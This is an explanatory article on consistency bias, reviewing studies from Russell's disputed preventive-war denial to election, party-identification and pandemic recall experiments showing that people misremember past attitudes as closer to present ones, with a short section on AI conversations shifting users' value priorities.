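# Misremembered past attitudes and unnoticed changes in one's own values

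## What does it mean not to notice that one's values have changed?

People do not always know that they have changed their minds. When asked what they used to think about a policy, a politician or a partner, they tend to describe a view closer to their present one than the view they expressed at the time was. This tendency, which psychologists call consistency bias, can make people believe that their opinion has stayed the same when it has changed. Psychologists have studied it since about 1970, often in experiments on students, and political scientists have looked for it in panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly.

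The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a well-documented but disputed case. After the Second World War, while only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In October 1953 he wrote to an American magazine, *The Nation*, that Communists had invented the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war. Two correspondents later showed him things he had said in 1947. In a 1959 letter, reprinted in The Spectator's *Philosophic doubt* (1970), Russell wrote that he had believed the denial "to be entirely correct at the time when I made it" and had read his old words with amazement. He added that he had no excuse to offer. In the draft he had given "the forgetfulness of old age" as an excuse, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 124468* (2013), but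 the phrase is missing from the published letter. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he again blamed his memory, which he said he had come to rely on "too unquestioningly".

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, doubts that Russell had really forgotten his earlier view. In his 1953 denial, Russell cited a 1951 letter in which he had admitted to once hoping that threats might bring the Russians round. He can hardly have completely forgotten a view that he had put in print two years before and was now citing. Perkins thinks that Russell did forget a harsher private letter from May 1948, in which he predicted that the Russians would not yield without war, and that he later had reasons to draw attention away from it. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, sees no cover-up. In Blitz's reading, the denials fitted what Russell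 had said in public, which was always a conditional threat and never a call for immediate attack, and the confusion lies in his later recollections.

It is hard to tell whether someone has failed to notice a change in their values, partly because the meaning of their words can change too. According to Perkins, Russell took "preventive war" to mean an unconditional attack in 1953, but by 1959 he was also using it for a conditional threat. Researchers who work with questionnaires call this problem response shift, a change in how people understand a question or use its scale, so that the same answer no longer means the same thing. Russell's old speech and later denial are poor evidence of whether he failed to notice a change, because nobody asked him the same question twice.

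### Attitudes, beliefs and values

Russell's case also shows that "changing one's mind" can mean several things. A belief is what a person takes to be true, whether or not they like it, such as Russell's expectation that Moscow would give in. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, distinguish believing something from liking it in much the same way. A student may believe that a trait is inherited without wishing it to be. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy or a candidate. Russell's support for the threat was an attitude. A value is a general goal, such as security or achievement, that a person weighs against others across many situations.

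The definition depends on how a person weighs values against each other. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives the example of someone who is offered a better job in another city while their partner wants to stay. That person may care about both advancement and the relationship, and the choice depends on which matters more to them. The paper's questionnaire is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges nineteen values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. A change in values is therefore a change in priorities, and it can happen while a person still cares about everything they cared about before.

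A person's attitudes can change while their values stay the same. On Blitz's reading, Russell changed his policy towards the Soviet Union as circumstances changed, but his aims remained world peace and an international government to secure it. It should also be possible for values to change without any large change in attitude. Somebody might come to rank security above freedom through small adjustments in a dozen opinions, none large enough to remember.

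Most of the evidence about unnoticed change concerns attitudes to single issues or beliefs about single propositions, and it applies only partly to values. One reason is that a person's ranking of their values generally changes over years, as Rahman and colleagues note, whereas a typical experiment ends within weeks. People have to remember further back to notice a change in their values, and there may be no persuasive essay or heated discussion to mark when it happened. That would make a change in values harder to notice than a change of attitude.

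Values may, however, be more stable than many other attitudes. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that people's answers to some survey questions varied almost at random from one interview to the next, while the attitudes he classed as symbolic were much more stable. If values are like these symbolic attitudes, people who assume that theirs haven't changed will usually be right. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, notes that the experiments by Wolfe and Williams dealt mostly with moderate beliefs, and that deeply held ones may behave differently and are harder to study because they are harder to shift. But assuming that one's values are stable doesn't help one notice when they do change.

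Value drift is the kind of change most likely to escape notice. It is a gradual change in the values of a person or population that does not come from deliberate reflection. Someone who examines a conviction and rejects it has also changed their values, but this is not drift, and they have a decision they can remember.

### Three questions about a change

People tend to confuse the questions of whether their view has changed, what changed it, and whether the change was for the better, and a confident answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all three. Awareness of change is knowing that one's attitude is different from what it was, and awareness of influence is knowing what changed it.

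A person can fail to notice that an opinion has changed, misidentify what influenced it, or misjudge whether it improved, and any of these mistakes can occur without the others. Suppose a woman knows that she has become harsher about crime over ten years but attributes this to a burglary, when the real cause was the local news she watched every evening. Her brother correctly says that he gets his views on immigration from a radio station, but he believes he has held them for as long as he has listened, when he actually held the opposite view for his first few years as a listener. Both of them may now hold sounder opinions than they used to, or worse ones. Even someone who knows the whole history of an opinion, including its causes, may misjudge whether it improved.

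By 1969 Russell had answers to all three questions. He now knew that he had once favoured the threat. He attributed his softer view of the Communist side to Stalin's death in 1953 and the Bikini bomb test of 1954, and he thought his old advice was no disgrace, since it might have averted the Cold War. Printed records from the time can confirm the first answer. The second is only his own account, and nobody can test it by observing the 1950s without the Bikini test. In more ordinary cases, a researcher can come close to such a test by exposing one group to an influence and keeping it from another. Whether a change was good is a question for ethics, which experiments of this kind can't settle. The first two questions are the subject here.

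### Measuring what a person has missed

To find out whether somebody has overlooked a change, a researcher needs three answers from that person: the original one, the present one, and the original one as the person now remembers it. Wolfe and Williams asked students at the start of a semester to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Some six to eleven weeks later, the students read a long one-sided text about the research, either for or against, and rated the same statement again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter then took that sheet away and handed them another, which asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. When the same team later varied whether the present or the recalled answer came first, the order made no difference to either answer.

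The literature has no standard name for the quantity of interest, the part of a real change that recall conceals. "Hidden share" will do:

hidden share = (recalled past − actual past) ÷ (present − actual past)

Suppose a woman rates a policy at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some years later she rates it at 60 and recalls her earlier rating as 50. Her rating has risen by 30 points, but she is aware of only 10. The hidden share of the change is the other 20 points, or two thirds.

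| Earlier rating as she recalls it | Hidden share | How she sees her own history |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1/3 | She moved further than she really did |
| 30 | 0 | She sees the whole change |
| 50 | 2/3 | She moved a little |
| 60 | 1 | She has always thought this |
| 70 | 4/3 | She moved the other way |

The hidden share is undefined for a person who did not change, and small errors in recall can alter it greatly for a person who barely did. After a real change of 2 points, for example, a recall error of 3 points gives a hidden share of 1.5. It is safer to calculate the share from the averages of a group that changed substantially, but this can hide differences between people. The average hidden share would be 0.5 if one person recalled all of their change and another recalled none of it.

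Plain forgetting can look like consistency bias. The woman who recalled 50 might have remembered nothing and guessed the middle of the scale. People whose attitudes moved away from the middle can help distinguish the two. Somebody who went from 30 down to 10 and guesses 50 has a hidden share of −1, whereas a memory drawn towards the present would be below 30 and give a positive figure. This problem affects Wolfe and Williams's study because they invited only students with answers near one end of the scale. Almost any memory error would move those students' recalled answers towards the middle, and a text that argued against them would move their attitudes the same way. To guard against this, they gave a randomly chosen half of the students a text that supported their view. Those students had as long to forget but less change to overlook, so the difference between the groups is more informative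 than the error in either one.

The first of the three numbers may also be unreliable. If a person had no settled opinion and produced one because a form required it, the gap between then and now may be partly noise, and the person has not missed anything by failing to recall that answer. Wolfe and Williams allow that some of their students may have formed their belief about spanking when they first reported it. This is another reason to be careful with Converse's shifting survey answers, since a person's answers can differ between two interviews without a change of mind.

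### Why not simply ask?

Asking people whether they have changed their minds would take much less work, but they can answer well only if they accurately remember what they used to think, which is the ability in question. Wolfe and Williams cite three earlier sets of experiments in which people's reports of change did not consistently match their before-and-after ratings. They also suspect that this mismatch has misled researchers about the well-known claim that people who read arguments on both sides of a controversy become more extreme in their views. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from studies that ask readers how they have changed, and comparisons of ratings before and after reading tend not to support it.

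Surveys often ask whether a piece of news makes the respondent more or less supportive of a politician. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that respondents often report the level of their attitude instead of the change in it. As a result, supporters say they have become more supportive and opponents say they have become more opposed (Barari et al., 2023). A voter who says that an indictment makes them more supportive of Donald Trump may mean only that they support him despite it. Unlike recalled ratings, which more often hide real changes, answers to the direct question can therefore indicate changes that never happened.

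Another fault of the news question is that it asks about change and cause at once. Graham and Coppock propose asking instead what the respondent's attitude would have been had they never learned the news. That is a better question, but it is about influence, and a person could answer it perfectly without knowing what they thought five years ago. Establishing that requires an answer written down at the time, which doesn't exist for most people on most subjects.

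### Why the question comes up about AI

Many people now use AI systems to draft what they write, choose what they read and talk through decisions, and these systems might change their values without anybody intending it. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that named no values and forbade the model to recommend anything; the rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Right afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next dilemma, which everybody handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A shift that fades within one sitting is not value drift, and the experiment cannot show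 whether years of such conversations would cause a lasting one. But the shift was in the same direction for all three models, so if the effect accumulated, a great many people's values would drift the same way. The usual way to detect that change would be to ask those same people to compare their present values with what they remember of their past ones.

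## How well do people remember what they used to think?

Goethals and Reckman (1973) changed the opinions of American high-school pupils and then tested whether the pupils remembered their original ones. They first asked for the pupils' views on thirty social issues, including bussing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their own neighbourhood so that black and white children would learn together. A week or two later, they telephoned the pupils and invited them to discuss bussing. According to a review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, each group contained three pupils who all supported bussing or all opposed it, and a fourth who was secretly working for the researchers. The fourth pupil had been given persuasive arguments and kept arguing against the other three pupils' view.

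The planted pupil made opponents of bussing much milder and turned most of its supporters against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answer, and reminded them that the researchers still had the forms and would check. A control group recalled its answers accurately, but the pupils in the discussion did not. Former opponents remembered a view much more favourable to bussing than the one they had given. Former supporters remembered, on average, having opposed bussing, and even remembered stronger opposition than the former opponents did.

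Ordinary forgetting cannot explain this, because the control group had no trouble remembering. Embarrassment might explain some of it, since a teenager who has just lost an argument may not want to admit it to the researchers, but the threat of a check gave the pupils a reason to be honest. Afterwards, none of them told the researchers that the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought. Bem and McConnell (1970) had already found a similar failure of memory in people who wrote essays against their own views.

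### How much of a change does recall hide?

The spanking experiments by Wolfe and Williams allow a more exact estimate. They chose the topic because they expected students' views on it to be easy to change, since few would have children or know the research. The first experiment had 128 students and the second 117. To combine the students who believed in spanking with those who did not, Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for one group, so a low number means a strong form of whatever the student believed at the start and a high number means the opposite belief.

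In the first experiment, students who read a text against their belief moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02 on a scale with a midpoint of 5. They recalled having started at 3.58, so they remembered only 0.44 points of a 1.79-point change and missed about 75% of it. In the second experiment, the average moved from 2.18 to 3.92 and the recalled starting point was 3.48, so students again missed about 75% of the change. In both experiments, the average student became less sure of the belief but did not change sides.

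But 75% is probably too high, because Wolfe and Williams chose students with extreme first answers. People often circle an extreme number partly by chance, because of a passing mood or a hasty reading, and would circle a milder one next time even if nothing had happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It must account for some of the movement from 2.23 to 4.02, and that part was not a change in attitude that the students failed to notice.

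Some students read a text supporting their belief, which should have left their attitudes unchanged or made them more extreme. In the first experiment, their average nevertheless moved towards the middle, from 2.06 to 2.48, and they recalled having started at 2.48. In the second, it moved from 2.33 to 2.65, a change small enough to be chance, and they recalled having started at 2.75. Their average recalled starting point was therefore off by 0.42 points in both experiments, even though hardly any persuasion had taken place.

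Subtracting this group's figures from the other's leaves the effect of the texts themselves. In the first experiment, readers of the opposing text moved 1.37 points further than readers of the supporting text, and their recall was off by an additional 0.93 points, a hidden share of 68%. The same subtraction gives 62% for the second experiment, so the students' recall missed roughly two thirds of the text's effect on their beliefs.

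Wolfe and Williams found no sign that careful readers are more likely to notice being persuaded. They tested how well the students had taken in the text by asking them to pick out sentences they had read and to answer questions about it. Nearly everyone did badly on the questions, so the second experiment replaced the questions with a task of listing the text's evidence. In both experiments, students who did better on these tests were no better at recalling what they had believed before, though the low scores on the questions make this result less than conclusive.

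### Changes over several years

Most people change their politics more slowly than in an hour-long laboratory experiment, and without an experimenter planning it. Panel studies can follow these changes by interviewing the same people repeatedly. *Reconstructing Past Partisanship* (Niemi, Katz and Newman, 1979) used interviews with the same Americans in 1972, 1974 and 1976. Interviewers asked them whether they thought of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents, whether they had ever thought of themselves differently, and if so when. Political scientists generally regarded this sense of belonging to a party as one of a voter's most durable traits.

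Between 1972 and 1976, about 26% of nearly 1,300 people moved from one of the three categories of party identification to another. By their own recollections in 1976, only about 5% had. Among those who had changed, 91% said they had not. Thirty-six people had switched from Democrat to Republican or the reverse, and 89% of them reported no change at all.

Some of the gap between actual and recalled change comes from the questions. Interviewers did not ask independents who leaned towards a party whether they had once belonged to it, so these people could not report some changes. But even when Niemi and colleagues set aside the ambiguous cases, 22.4% had changed and only 3.6% recalled a change. A more serious problem is that some people may never have been firmly attached to a party, and so had little to remember. Niemi and colleagues doubt whether the question always measures the deep loyalty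 it is meant to. This explanation is less plausible for people who switched from one major party to the other, and their recall was no better, though there were only three dozen of them.

The result was almost the same in two other panels of American adults, where 93% (1956 to 1960) and 92% (1965 to 1973) of the people who had changed reported no change. Young people interviewed in their last year of high school in 1965 and again in 1973 were more willing to say that they had changed, but no better at judging whether they had. Even so, 67% of those who had changed said that they had stayed the same, and 16% of those who had stayed the same said that they had changed, a mistake that adults seldom made. At least 29% of the young people's reconstructed histories were wrong, compared with about 19% or 20% in the adult panels.

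People who remember a change may later forget it. In the 1972–76 panel, a quarter of respondents contradicted themselves between interviews about whether they had ever changed party, even after Niemi and colleagues allowed for changes made between the interviews. A single interview would not have shown which respondents were reliable. Those interested in politics did a little better, but even people who said they followed public affairs most of the time had an error rate of at least 14%. That figure is a minimum because the questions were ambiguous and doubtful answers were not counted as errors.

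Party labels are too crude to show whether somebody remembers a small shift. Markus (1986), as the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes it in *Commitment and Self-Consistency Bias In Psychology*, studied attitudes to particular issues over a longer period. In 1973 and again in 1982, 898 parents and 1,135 of their children gave their opinions on matters such as equality between the sexes, the rights of people accused of crimes and the legalisation of marijuana. Both generations had become more conservative overall. In 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 answers. About a third of these recollections were correct, and about a third were wrong by three points or more on a seven-point scale.

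An error of three points is large, since it is the distance from the middle of the scale to either end. After nine years, much of this must be plain forgetting. But the errors went towards the present opinion much more often than away from it, which is the evidence for consistency bias. People who had supported legalisation in 1973 and later turned against it tended to remember their earlier support as weaker than it was. The third who were correct may not all have remembered, because somebody whose opinion had stayed the same could get the right answer by repeating their present one.

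People make similar mistakes when they recall what medical treatment they said they would want if they became seriously ill. Gready and colleagues (2000) and Sharman and colleagues (2008) found that many people change these wishes over time, and that most of them believe they have always wanted what they want now. A woman whose wishes have changed since she wrote instructions for her doctors could therefore fail to update the document because she thinks it already describes what she wants.

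### American voters in 2016

Psychologists used the 2016 United States presidential election to study how attitudes and memories change together. In May of that year, they asked 602 American adults to rate the Republicans Donald Trump and Ted Cruz and the Democrats Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). Trump had just become the presumptive Republican nominee, and Clinton was well ahead of Sanders. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were more likely to be Democrats than Americans overall. Shortly before the general election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and then tried to recall their May ratings. In January 2017, 329 of them tried to recall how they had felt just before the election.

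The psychologists sorted the volunteers by party and by which candidate they had supported in the primaries. Most of the groups' average ratings of Clinton and Trump barely changed between May and the election, but four changed by more than four points, enough to calculate a hidden share.

| Voters and the candidate they rated | Rating in May | Rating before the election | May rating as recalled | Hidden share |
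|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who had not backed Clinton, on Clinton | 42.1 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 57% |
| Republicans who had backed Trump, on Trump | 83.9 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 53% |
| Democrats who had not backed Clinton, on Trump | 12.2 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 55% |
| Independents, on Trump | 26.5 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 57% |

The last two rows help to rule out plain forgetting. Democrats and independents who came to dislike Trump more had moved away from the middle, and they remembered their earlier ratings as further from the middle than they had been. If they had forgotten and guessed near the middle, they would have made the opposite error. The hidden share was about the same as in the first two rows, where ratings had moved towards the middle.

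Group averages can hide people who moved in opposite directions, so the psychologists also predicted each person's recalled rating from both the rating given in May and the present one. With all the ratings on a common scale, the May rating had a weight of 0.37 and the present rating 0.58. In January the weights were almost the same, 0.38 for the rating voters were trying to recall and 0.59 for the present one. A voter's present rating was a better predictor of what they would say they had thought in May than the rating they had actually given then.

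The comparison is biased a little toward the present rating over the May rating. People gave the present and recalled ratings in the same sitting, on the same sliders, so a passing mood or a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would have affected both. The May rating had its own chance influences, which nobody could be expected to remember. People also gave their present rating first, so they may have started from it when they tried to recall the old one. Wolfe and Williams later varied the order of their own two questions and found that it made no difference. This is some reassurance, though they asked about a single belief and these voters were rating four politicians.

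After recalling their May ratings, the volunteers rated their own accuracy from "completely guessing" to "completely accurate". The more confident they were, the more closely their recollections followed their present views. The effect was small, but nothing suggests that voters who feel sure of an old opinion remember it better. Whether people were Democrats or Republicans, valued consistency, or tended to describe themselves in flattering terms made no statistically significant difference.

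In January the psychologists explained in a short passage how present attitudes can bias memories of past ones, and asked the volunteers whether this might have happened to them. Of the 326 who answered, 24% conceded that it might have, including those who said they had no idea. The other 76% included both people who denied it and people whose answers never mentioned memory. Some of those who flatly denied it had changed their rating of Trump or Clinton by more than 30 points since the spring. Those who conceded the possibility had shown less bias than the others when recalling their May ratings, but not when recalling their ratings from just before the election. These mixed results are not enough to conclude that admitting the bias protects people from it.

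The same volunteers also read eighteen short news items, six of them invented, and said which ones they remembered. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to "remember" the three false stories that flattered Trump or damaged Clinton. Democrats showed no such tendency with the three that suited them. Party therefore affected false memories of events, but it made no detectable difference to how much people's present attitudes influenced their memories of past attitudes.

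Levine (1997) found a similar pattern in memories of emotion during an earlier election. In 1992 the independent candidate Ross Perot quit the race and re-entered it months later. Supporters who turned against him when he withdrew but eventually voted for him remembered less anger at his withdrawal than they had reported at the time. Those who never returned to him remembered their anger accurately.

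### Memories of the pandemic

The election study followed people for a few months, and most of their attitudes changed only slightly. The COVID-19 pandemic affected people's lives far more, and large surveys recorded their views at the time. For *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) went back in late 2022 to 1,644 German adults who had answered such a survey in the summer of 2020 or the following winter. They asked the same questions again, then asked people to recall their earlier answers. The questions covered beliefs, such as how likely the person was to catch the virus, attitudes, such as trust in the government, and behavior, such as wearing a mask. To help people remember the earlier period, the researchers described the state of the pandemic at that time and showed them a chart of cases.

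Vaccinated people had originally rated their chance of infection at 3.68 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, but recalled having rated it at 4.30. The error was larger among those who identified strongly with being vaccinated, such as by saying they were proud of it. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with that status recalled having thought infection less likely. Sprengholz and colleagues found that people's present answers to this question predicted their recollections, with no detectable effect of their original answers.

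These results show two distortions. The first is the familiar one, in which people remember their past answer as closer to their present view than it was. The second shifts remembered answers in a direction that depends on which side of the vaccination dispute a person was on, and it appears even among people whose past and present answers were the same. It can lead someone to remember having feared the virus more than they did then or do now.

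One of the paper's referees at *Nature* was unsure how to interpret the second distortion. In the published *Peer Review File*, the referee objected that vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in many respects, and that their answers might express general contentment or discontent instead of a memory. Sprengholz and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for life satisfaction. This addresses the concern about general contentment but leaves open whether two years of different news and conversations had given the two groups different information from which to reconstruct the past.

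People's memory bias in one direction or the other was correlated with how appropriate they now thought the government's measures had been. The correlation was 0.24 in the first study and somewhat higher in the later ones. The data can't show whether the biased memories led to the judgements or the reverse.

Stroom (2025), in *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, surveyed 772 Dutch people working from home in June 2020 and surveyed them again around the start of December. Both times, they rated their productivity, their stress, their relations with colleagues and their satisfaction with life outside work. In December they also recalled their June ratings. The recalled rating was closer to the December rating than to the actual June rating in 60% to 81% of cases, depending on the question, and in 62% of cases for productivity. The study is only indirect evidence about attitudes,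 because people were rating their circumstances, which can change without any change of mind. But it suggests that people's present views can distort their memories even on matters where they haven't taken sides.

Stroom's results also show that individual memory errors can cancel out across a group. Recalled June ratings of productivity did not differ significantly overall from the ratings given in June, because some people erred upwards and others downwards. For stress, however, the ratings people gave at the time showed no significant change between June and December, while comparing recalled June ratings with December ratings suggested a clear one. A survey that relied only on recall would have reported a change that the original answers did not support.

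Stroom thinks people still remember trends, because their memories of March and June had shifted by similar amounts by the second survey. If so, someone could misremember how productive they had been in both months and still be right that they had improved. But nobody had surveyed these workers in March, so Stroom was comparing two recollections of that month with each other. The result shows that people described the spring fairly consistently, but not whether their descriptions were accurate.

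### Warnings and rewards

In a second study, Sprengholz and colleagues found that neither a reward for accuracy nor information about common recall errors significantly improved people's memory of their earlier answers on any of six questions. The 3,105 participants, in Germany and Austria, had answered a survey in December 2021 and tried to recall their answers early in 2023. One group could win 100 euros in a lottery, with more entries for more accurate recall. Another learned about the errors other people make in such recollections, and a third received no help. The reward or the information should have helped if people misremembered only because they made little effort and repeated their present answers.

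Both attempts to improve recall were weak. A referee pointed out that a single prize of 100 euros was a weak incentive for so many participants, and that in an earlier experiment each participant could win 50 euros for correct recall. For the warning, the researchers asked people to guess what share of a group of 100 had underestimated their earlier answers, then gave them a figure that varied at random from 10% to 90%. Somebody told that only 10% had made this mistake might reasonably have felt reassured. Sprengholz and colleagues report that people in this group spent longer on the instructions and recall than the others, a median of 94 seconds against 45 for those who had no help, so they had probably read the information. The study found no improvement, but its statistical tests could not exclude an effect large enough to matter, and it is still unclear whether a better warning would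 work.

After the referees' criticism, the researchers ran another study with a larger reward. In July 2023 they asked 906 vaccinated Germans to recall answers from 2021. They told half of them that they would compare one randomly chosen recollection with the original answer. An exact match would earn 25 euros, and larger errors lowered the chance of winning. This time recall improved on some questions. For trust in the government, the reward made recollections depend less on people's present answers and more on their original ones. For the likelihood of infection, the researchers estimated that people offered no reward overstated their earlier rating by about 1.6 points, and that the reward cut this error by only about 0.4 points.

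Money can't restore a lost memory, so some of these people must have remembered more about their earlier views than they would have reported without the reward. Sprengholz and colleagues go further and treat the improvement as evidence that people are motivated to distort the past. They had also asked what time of day each person had filled in the 2021 survey, which nobody has a reason to misremember, and the reward made no significant difference to those answers. But hardly anyone could be expected to remember that two years later, so the reward may have failed there because there was no memory to retrieve.

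### Choices and degrees

People are much better at remembering a choice. In the 2016 election study, 90% of the Democrats who had supported Clinton in May correctly recalled this in the autumn. Those who still supported her could have answered correctly just by reporting their current view. But 91% of the 182 Democrats who had wanted someone else also remembered that Clinton had not been their first choice, even though most Democrats planned to vote for her by then.

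These are the same Democrats as in the first row of the table. They remembered whom they had supported, but in the same session they recalled only a little under half of how much they had warmed to Clinton. A Sanders supporter could know that she had wanted Sanders and still underestimate how much she had disliked Clinton. She could also remember her choice without noticing that her attitude had changed, because she may still think Sanders was the better candidate.

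Republicans remembered their choices less well. Of those who had supported someone other than Trump, 25% recalled having supported him, while 13% of his early supporters recalled having preferred someone else. The groups had only 65 and 47 people, and the difference between the two percentages could be due to chance.

Nine in ten of the adults who moved between the categories "Democrat", "Republican" and "independent" reported no move, so it isn't simply the case that people remember categories and forget degrees. The high overall accuracy of the panels hides this, because most people had not changed and could answer correctly by assuming they hadn't. People may remember an old position better when it was tied to an event. A person can stop thinking of themselves as a Democrat without doing anything, whereas supporting a candidate in a primary involves a particular contest with named rivals,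 and perhaps arguments with friends and a trip to the polling station.

People also seem to remember their past attitudes better when they felt strongly about them and when less time has passed. Markus found that people recalled their earlier position better on issues they felt strongly about. Dean describes a study by Scharfe and Bartholomew (1998) in which people rated the stability of their romantic relationships and tried eight months later to recall what they had said. Most were reasonably accurate, though the others' errors were still biased towards their present view.

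None of these studies asked people to recall how they used to rank their values, but with values too, people may remember what they chose more easily than how strongly they felt. A man who left a well-paid job to look after his children can probably say when he did it, but he may have much more trouble saying how important money was to him ten years earlier.

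## Why does memory make the past resemble the present?

When people are asked what they used to think, they often have no stored answer. Someone who once read about bail reform and mildly approved of it probably never put a number on that approval. In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross argued that people in this position infer their old attitude from their present one. In Lowenthal and Loewenstein's summary of the theory, people start with what they think now and adjust for how much they believe they have changed. Unless they have a particular reason to think otherwise, they assume they have changed little. This assumption is called a theory of stability, and when it is wrong, people recall their old attitude as closer to their present one than it was.

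Ross's account also predicts that people who wrongly believe they have changed will make the opposite error, remembering a past that differs too much from the present. Michael Conway and Ross tested this in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984) with university students who had signed up for a study skills course. The students rated their skills, and then a randomly chosen group took the course while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Afterwards, those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. The course did not raise the students' grades, so much of the improvement they perceived probably came from remembering a worse starting point.

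A belief about ageing may have a similar effect on political memories. Many people think that everyone grows more conservative with age, though Lowenthal and Loewenstein say this appears to be incorrect. Older people who believe it may remember being more progressive in their youth than they were. In Markus's study, parents thought their politics had changed more over about a decade than their children thought their own had, although the two generations did not differ significantly in how much they had actually changed.

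Strong feelings might distort memory even when people have no theory about how their attitudes change. Lowenthal and Loewenstein suggest that people who are worked up about an issue find it hard to imagine being calm about it, so they overestimate how much it used to bother them. People whose anger has faded would underestimate how much it did. This could explain some misremembered attitudes about scandals or wars, but probably not about a dry question such as which level of government should run welfare.

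### The wish to have been right

People may also misremember their attitudes because they want to have been consistent, or to have been right all along. If so, they should distort their memories most when being inconsistent would embarrass them. The evidence is mixed. In the study of American voters in 2016, people who valued consistency showed no detectable extra bias. Paying Germans for accuracy improved some of their recollections of the pandemic, but this may be because they tried harder to remember rather than because they overcame a wish to distort.

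Greenwald's *The Totalitarian Ego* (1980) compares the mind to the ruling party in George Orwell's *1984*, which rewrites old records so that it never appears to have changed its policy. Greenwald argues that people similarly revise their memories when they learn something new, which lets them correct a mistake while still feeling that they were never wrong. The paper cites experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people the answers to general-knowledge questions and asked how likely they would have thought those answers beforehand. The participants overestimated how much they had known.

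Although Greenwald drew a comparison with a dictatorship, he offered his account as an alternative to explanations based on motives. He argued that such biases survive because they keep a large store of knowledge in order. A library that reshelved all its books whenever someone devised a better catalogue would have less time for other work, and readers would struggle to find books shelved under the old system. Likewise, people who keep their existing categories can find what they have stored in memory. This is a plausible reason for people to be slow to adopt new ideas, but a weaker explanation of why they forget an old opinion after adopting a new one, since a library can buy a new edition of a book and still keep the old one.

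Greenwald also recognised an exception. When people compare their past and present selves on something that can be better or worse, such as a skill, they may see an improvement that never happened. Conway and Ross found this four years later, but their experiment does not show whether the cause was a motive or an inference. The students who took the course presumably hoped and expected that it would help them, and either the hope or the expectation would have given them a reason to remember being worse at the start.

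### The order of the questions

People who have just written down their present view may start from it when they recall the old one and adjust too little, a mistake psychologists call anchoring. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wolfe and Williams varied the order of the two questions and found that it made no difference.

Bem and McConnell's experiment suggests the same thing. Some students had to recall their earlier opinion straight after writing an essay against it. According to Greenwald's account, what they recalled matched the opinion that writing the essay normally produced. The bias therefore does not seem to depend on seeing one's present answer on paper. People could still be anchoring on a present view they have not yet stated, but that would be very hard to distinguish from the process Ross described.

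### How a sensible guess can hide a change

People could show consistency bias even if they reasoned well from what they knew. Suppose a man has a faint memory of how he once rated a policy, and also knows roughly how far such ratings tend to move over the years. His memory is usually wrong by about *s* points, and attitudes like his usually change by about *t* points. In statistical terms, *s* and *t* are standard deviations, and their squares are variances. If both the errors and the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, this is the estimate with the smallest average squared error:

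best estimate of the past = *w* × present view + (1 − *w*) × remembered view

*w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²)

The weight *w* on the present view rises as memory gets worse and falls as attitudes become more changeable. In a made-up example where *s* is 10 and *t* is 5, *w* is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. Suppose the man rated the policy at 40 and now rates it at 60. His memory may be too high or too low, but on average it will point to 40, and his best estimate will then be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 56. He has moved 20 points but will think he has moved about 4. He misses 80% of the change, which is the same as *w*.

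| Real change | Change he notices, on average | Typical error of his estimate | Typical error if he trusted only his memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 16.1 | 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 32.1 | 10 |

The rule works well for people whose attitudes change as little as expected. In a population where changes average about 5 points, its typical error is about 4.5, slightly better than the error of about 5 from repeating one's present view and much better than relying on memory alone. But people who have changed by more than about 12 points would do better to trust their memory, because the rule treats most of the gap between their memory and their present view as memory error. The larger the real change, the more points of it they mistake for memory error, though not necessarily a larger proportion.

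The same formula can produce Conway and Ross's result. A student who expects to have improved by 10 points would subtract 10 points from the present rating before combining it with the memory. If the student had not improved and *w* was 0.8, they would remember starting 8 points lower than they did.

In the real studies, recall hid less than 80% of the change. Among the voters of 2016, it hid about 55%, which the formula would give if the typical error in their memories were about 1.1 times the typical change. Wolfe and Williams found that it hid two thirds, which would need a ratio of about 1.4. These figures don't prove that people reason this way, because the formula can produce any hidden share between 0 and 100% if the ratio is chosen to fit. A better test would be whether the bias grows as memories fade and is smaller for attitudes people know to be changeable.

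### Memories that move away from the present

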